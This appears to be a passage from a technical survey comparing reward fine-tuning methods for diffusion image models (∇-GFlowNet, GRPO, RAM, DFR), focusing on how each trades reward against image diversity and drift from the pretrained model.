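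The DRaFT-40 figure may also be wrong. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report the same diversity, 41.98 with a standard error of 2.14, for DRaFT-40 after 500 updates, when its ImageReward was −1.427. An exact match at such different rewards is unlikely, so one of the two entries may have been copied by mistake.

The discrete adjoint also shows that having the right optimum isn't enough. It and Adjoint Matching both have the tilted distribution as their theoretical solution, but the discrete adjoint made much less progress towards it in similar time. Without sampling noise, its ImageReward was −0.552 after about 42 hours, compared with 0.778 for Adjoint Matching with the same λ.

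### Gradient-informed GFlowNets

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, proposed another way to aim for the tilt. GFlowNets are generative models trained to sample outputs with probability proportional to a given reward. The training condition, called detailed balance, requires the flow of probability along each sampling step to match the flow back:

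p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)·F(x_t) = q(x_t | x_{t−1})·F(x_{t−1}),

where q is the process that adds noise and F is an unnormalized density. The method, ∇-GFlowNet, takes the gradient of the logarithm of both sides with respect to x_{t−1}. It then subtracts the same equation for the pretrained model. Both models share q, so that term cancels, leaving

∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) − ∇log p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) = ∇log F̃(x_{t−1}),

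where F̃ is the ratio of the two densities. At the finished image, the right side must equal ∇r/β. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides, along with a matching loss for the gradient with respect to x_t. If both losses and the condition at the finished image hold exactly, the model samples from the tilted distribution.

The right side is unknown for noisy images, so a second network helps estimate it. The estimate starts from the same reward gradient that ReFL uses, taken at the one-step guess x̂_0, and the second network learns a correction to it. The corrected gradient sets how far the model should differ from the pretrained one, as g does in Adjoint Matching.

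This paper also compares its method directly with reward backpropagation. The baselines include ReFL, DRaFT-1 and DRaFT-LV, and the rewards are the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and ImageReward. In their introduction, Liu, Xiao and colleagues claim that their method produces more diverse samples than existing methods that use reward gradients.

Liu and colleagues, an independent group, later compared ∇-GFlowNet with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in their DRIFT experiments. They ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty. Each cell below gives the reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1, followed by DreamSim diversity.

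| Base model and reward | Pretrained | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | ∇-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.27; 0.75 | 0.59; 0.38 | 0.55; 0.42 | 0.56; 0.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 0.30; 0.75 | 0.54; 0.42 | 0.60; 0.43 | 0.60; 0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.17; 0.65 | 0.74; 0.38 | 0.74; 0.40 | 0.71; 0.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.23; 0.65 | 0.77; 0.39 | 0.79; 0.40 | 0.73; 0.40 |

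∇-GFlowNet kept slightly more diversity than unpenalized GRPO in every setting and about as much as GRPO with the penalty, but it still lost 38% to 44% of the pretrained model's diversity. A method that targets the tilted distribution can therefore still produce far less varied images than the pretrained model. The size of the loss depends on the reward weight, and the comparison gives only one result per method and setting.

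DRIFT had higher reward and higher DreamSim diversity than ∇-GFlowNet in all four settings. This is consistent with the theory, because the tilted distribution has the lowest KL divergence at a given reward but not necessarily the highest DreamSim diversity.

### What a stronger velocity penalty preserves

Passaro and colleagues question whether the usual penalty, the squared difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained velocities, is the best way to preserve the pretrained distribution. This penalty acts on the sampling process and controls the finished images only indirectly. If fine-tuning only changes which seed produces which image, the KL divergence between the pretrained and fine-tuned image distributions is zero, but the velocity penalty can still be large.

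This is compatible with the proof for the memoryless schedule. The KL divergence between sampling paths equals the KL divergence between finished images plus a term for changes in how the sampler reaches each image. That term is zero at the exact optimum of the memoryless problem, but it can be positive during training. If a run stops early, much of its penalty may come from changes that don't affect the distribution of images. The methods that Passaro and colleagues study also weight the sampling times heuristically, which weakens the link to the KL divergence.

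Their own method, DFR (Distributional Functional Rewards), keeps the velocity penalty and adds a term that depends on the distribution of finished images. One version gives each image x the bonus

E_{x′~p}[ d(x, x′) ] − E_{y~p_ref}[ d(x, y) ],

where d is a power of the distance between latents. The first part rewards an image for being far from the current model's other images, and the second penalizes it for being far from the pretrained model's. They derive this bonus, DFR-MMD, from the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions. DFR-FD uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of image features. DFR-DS rewards DreamSim diversity, with the same kind of bonus as DRIFT.

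The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two tasks. GenEval tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement, and the OCR task tests whether the image displays the requested text. The baseline was RAM (Reinforce Adjoint Matching), which trains a model on its own samples and weights each sample by its reward. Passaro and colleagues varied RAM's velocity penalty β and compared models at the first checkpoint to reach a fixed task score. They trained with three seeds per setting and measured 64 images per prompt.

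In the table, drift is the Fréchet distance from the pretrained model's images for the same prompt, and lower is better. Diversity is measured with a version of DreamSim that none of the methods trained on. A dash means that at least one seed failed to reach the target.

| Method | Drift, GenEval 0.95 | Diversity, GenEval 0.95 | Drift, OCR 0.96 | Diversity, OCR 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | | 0.302 | | 0.258 |
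| RAM, β = 1 | 132.9 | 0.163 | not tested | not tested |
| RAM, β = 2 | 117.0 | 0.170 | 219.1 | 0.128 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 113.2 | 0.184 | – | – |
| RAM, β = 4 | – | – | 138.0 | 0.185 |
| RAM, β = 5 | not tested | not tested | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| DFR-MMD | 111.2 | 0.200 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| DFR-FD | 111.0 | 0.199 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| DFR-DS | 114.6 | 0.218 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty's strength better than most, because the models have the same task score. On the OCR task, raising β from 2 to 5 increased diversity by half and greatly reduced drift, but training took about twice as long. On GenEval, the gain in diversity was small; even the best RAM setting kept only 61% of the pretrained model's diversity, and β = 4 prevented the model from reaching the target.

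A stronger penalty therefore helped only until it began to keep the model from reaching the target reward. The strength at which this happens is uncertain, since on the OCR task all three seeds reached the target at β = 4 and 5 but not at β = 3. All three versions of DFR had higher diversity than any RAM setting on both tasks, although DFR-MMD's lead on the OCR task was within the variation between seeds. DFR-DS had the highest diversity, while the other two stayed closer to the pretrained model on the OCR task.

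These experiments don't include DRaFT, AlignProp or ReFL. DFR, RAM and DRIFT use policy-gradient-style updates, so the results may not carry over to direct reward backpropagation. A differentiable diversity bonus could also be added to direct backpropagation methods, but the one that Clark and colleagues tried mostly compared images of different animals. DFR-MMD and DFR-DS compare images generated for the same prompt, which encourages variety across seeds.
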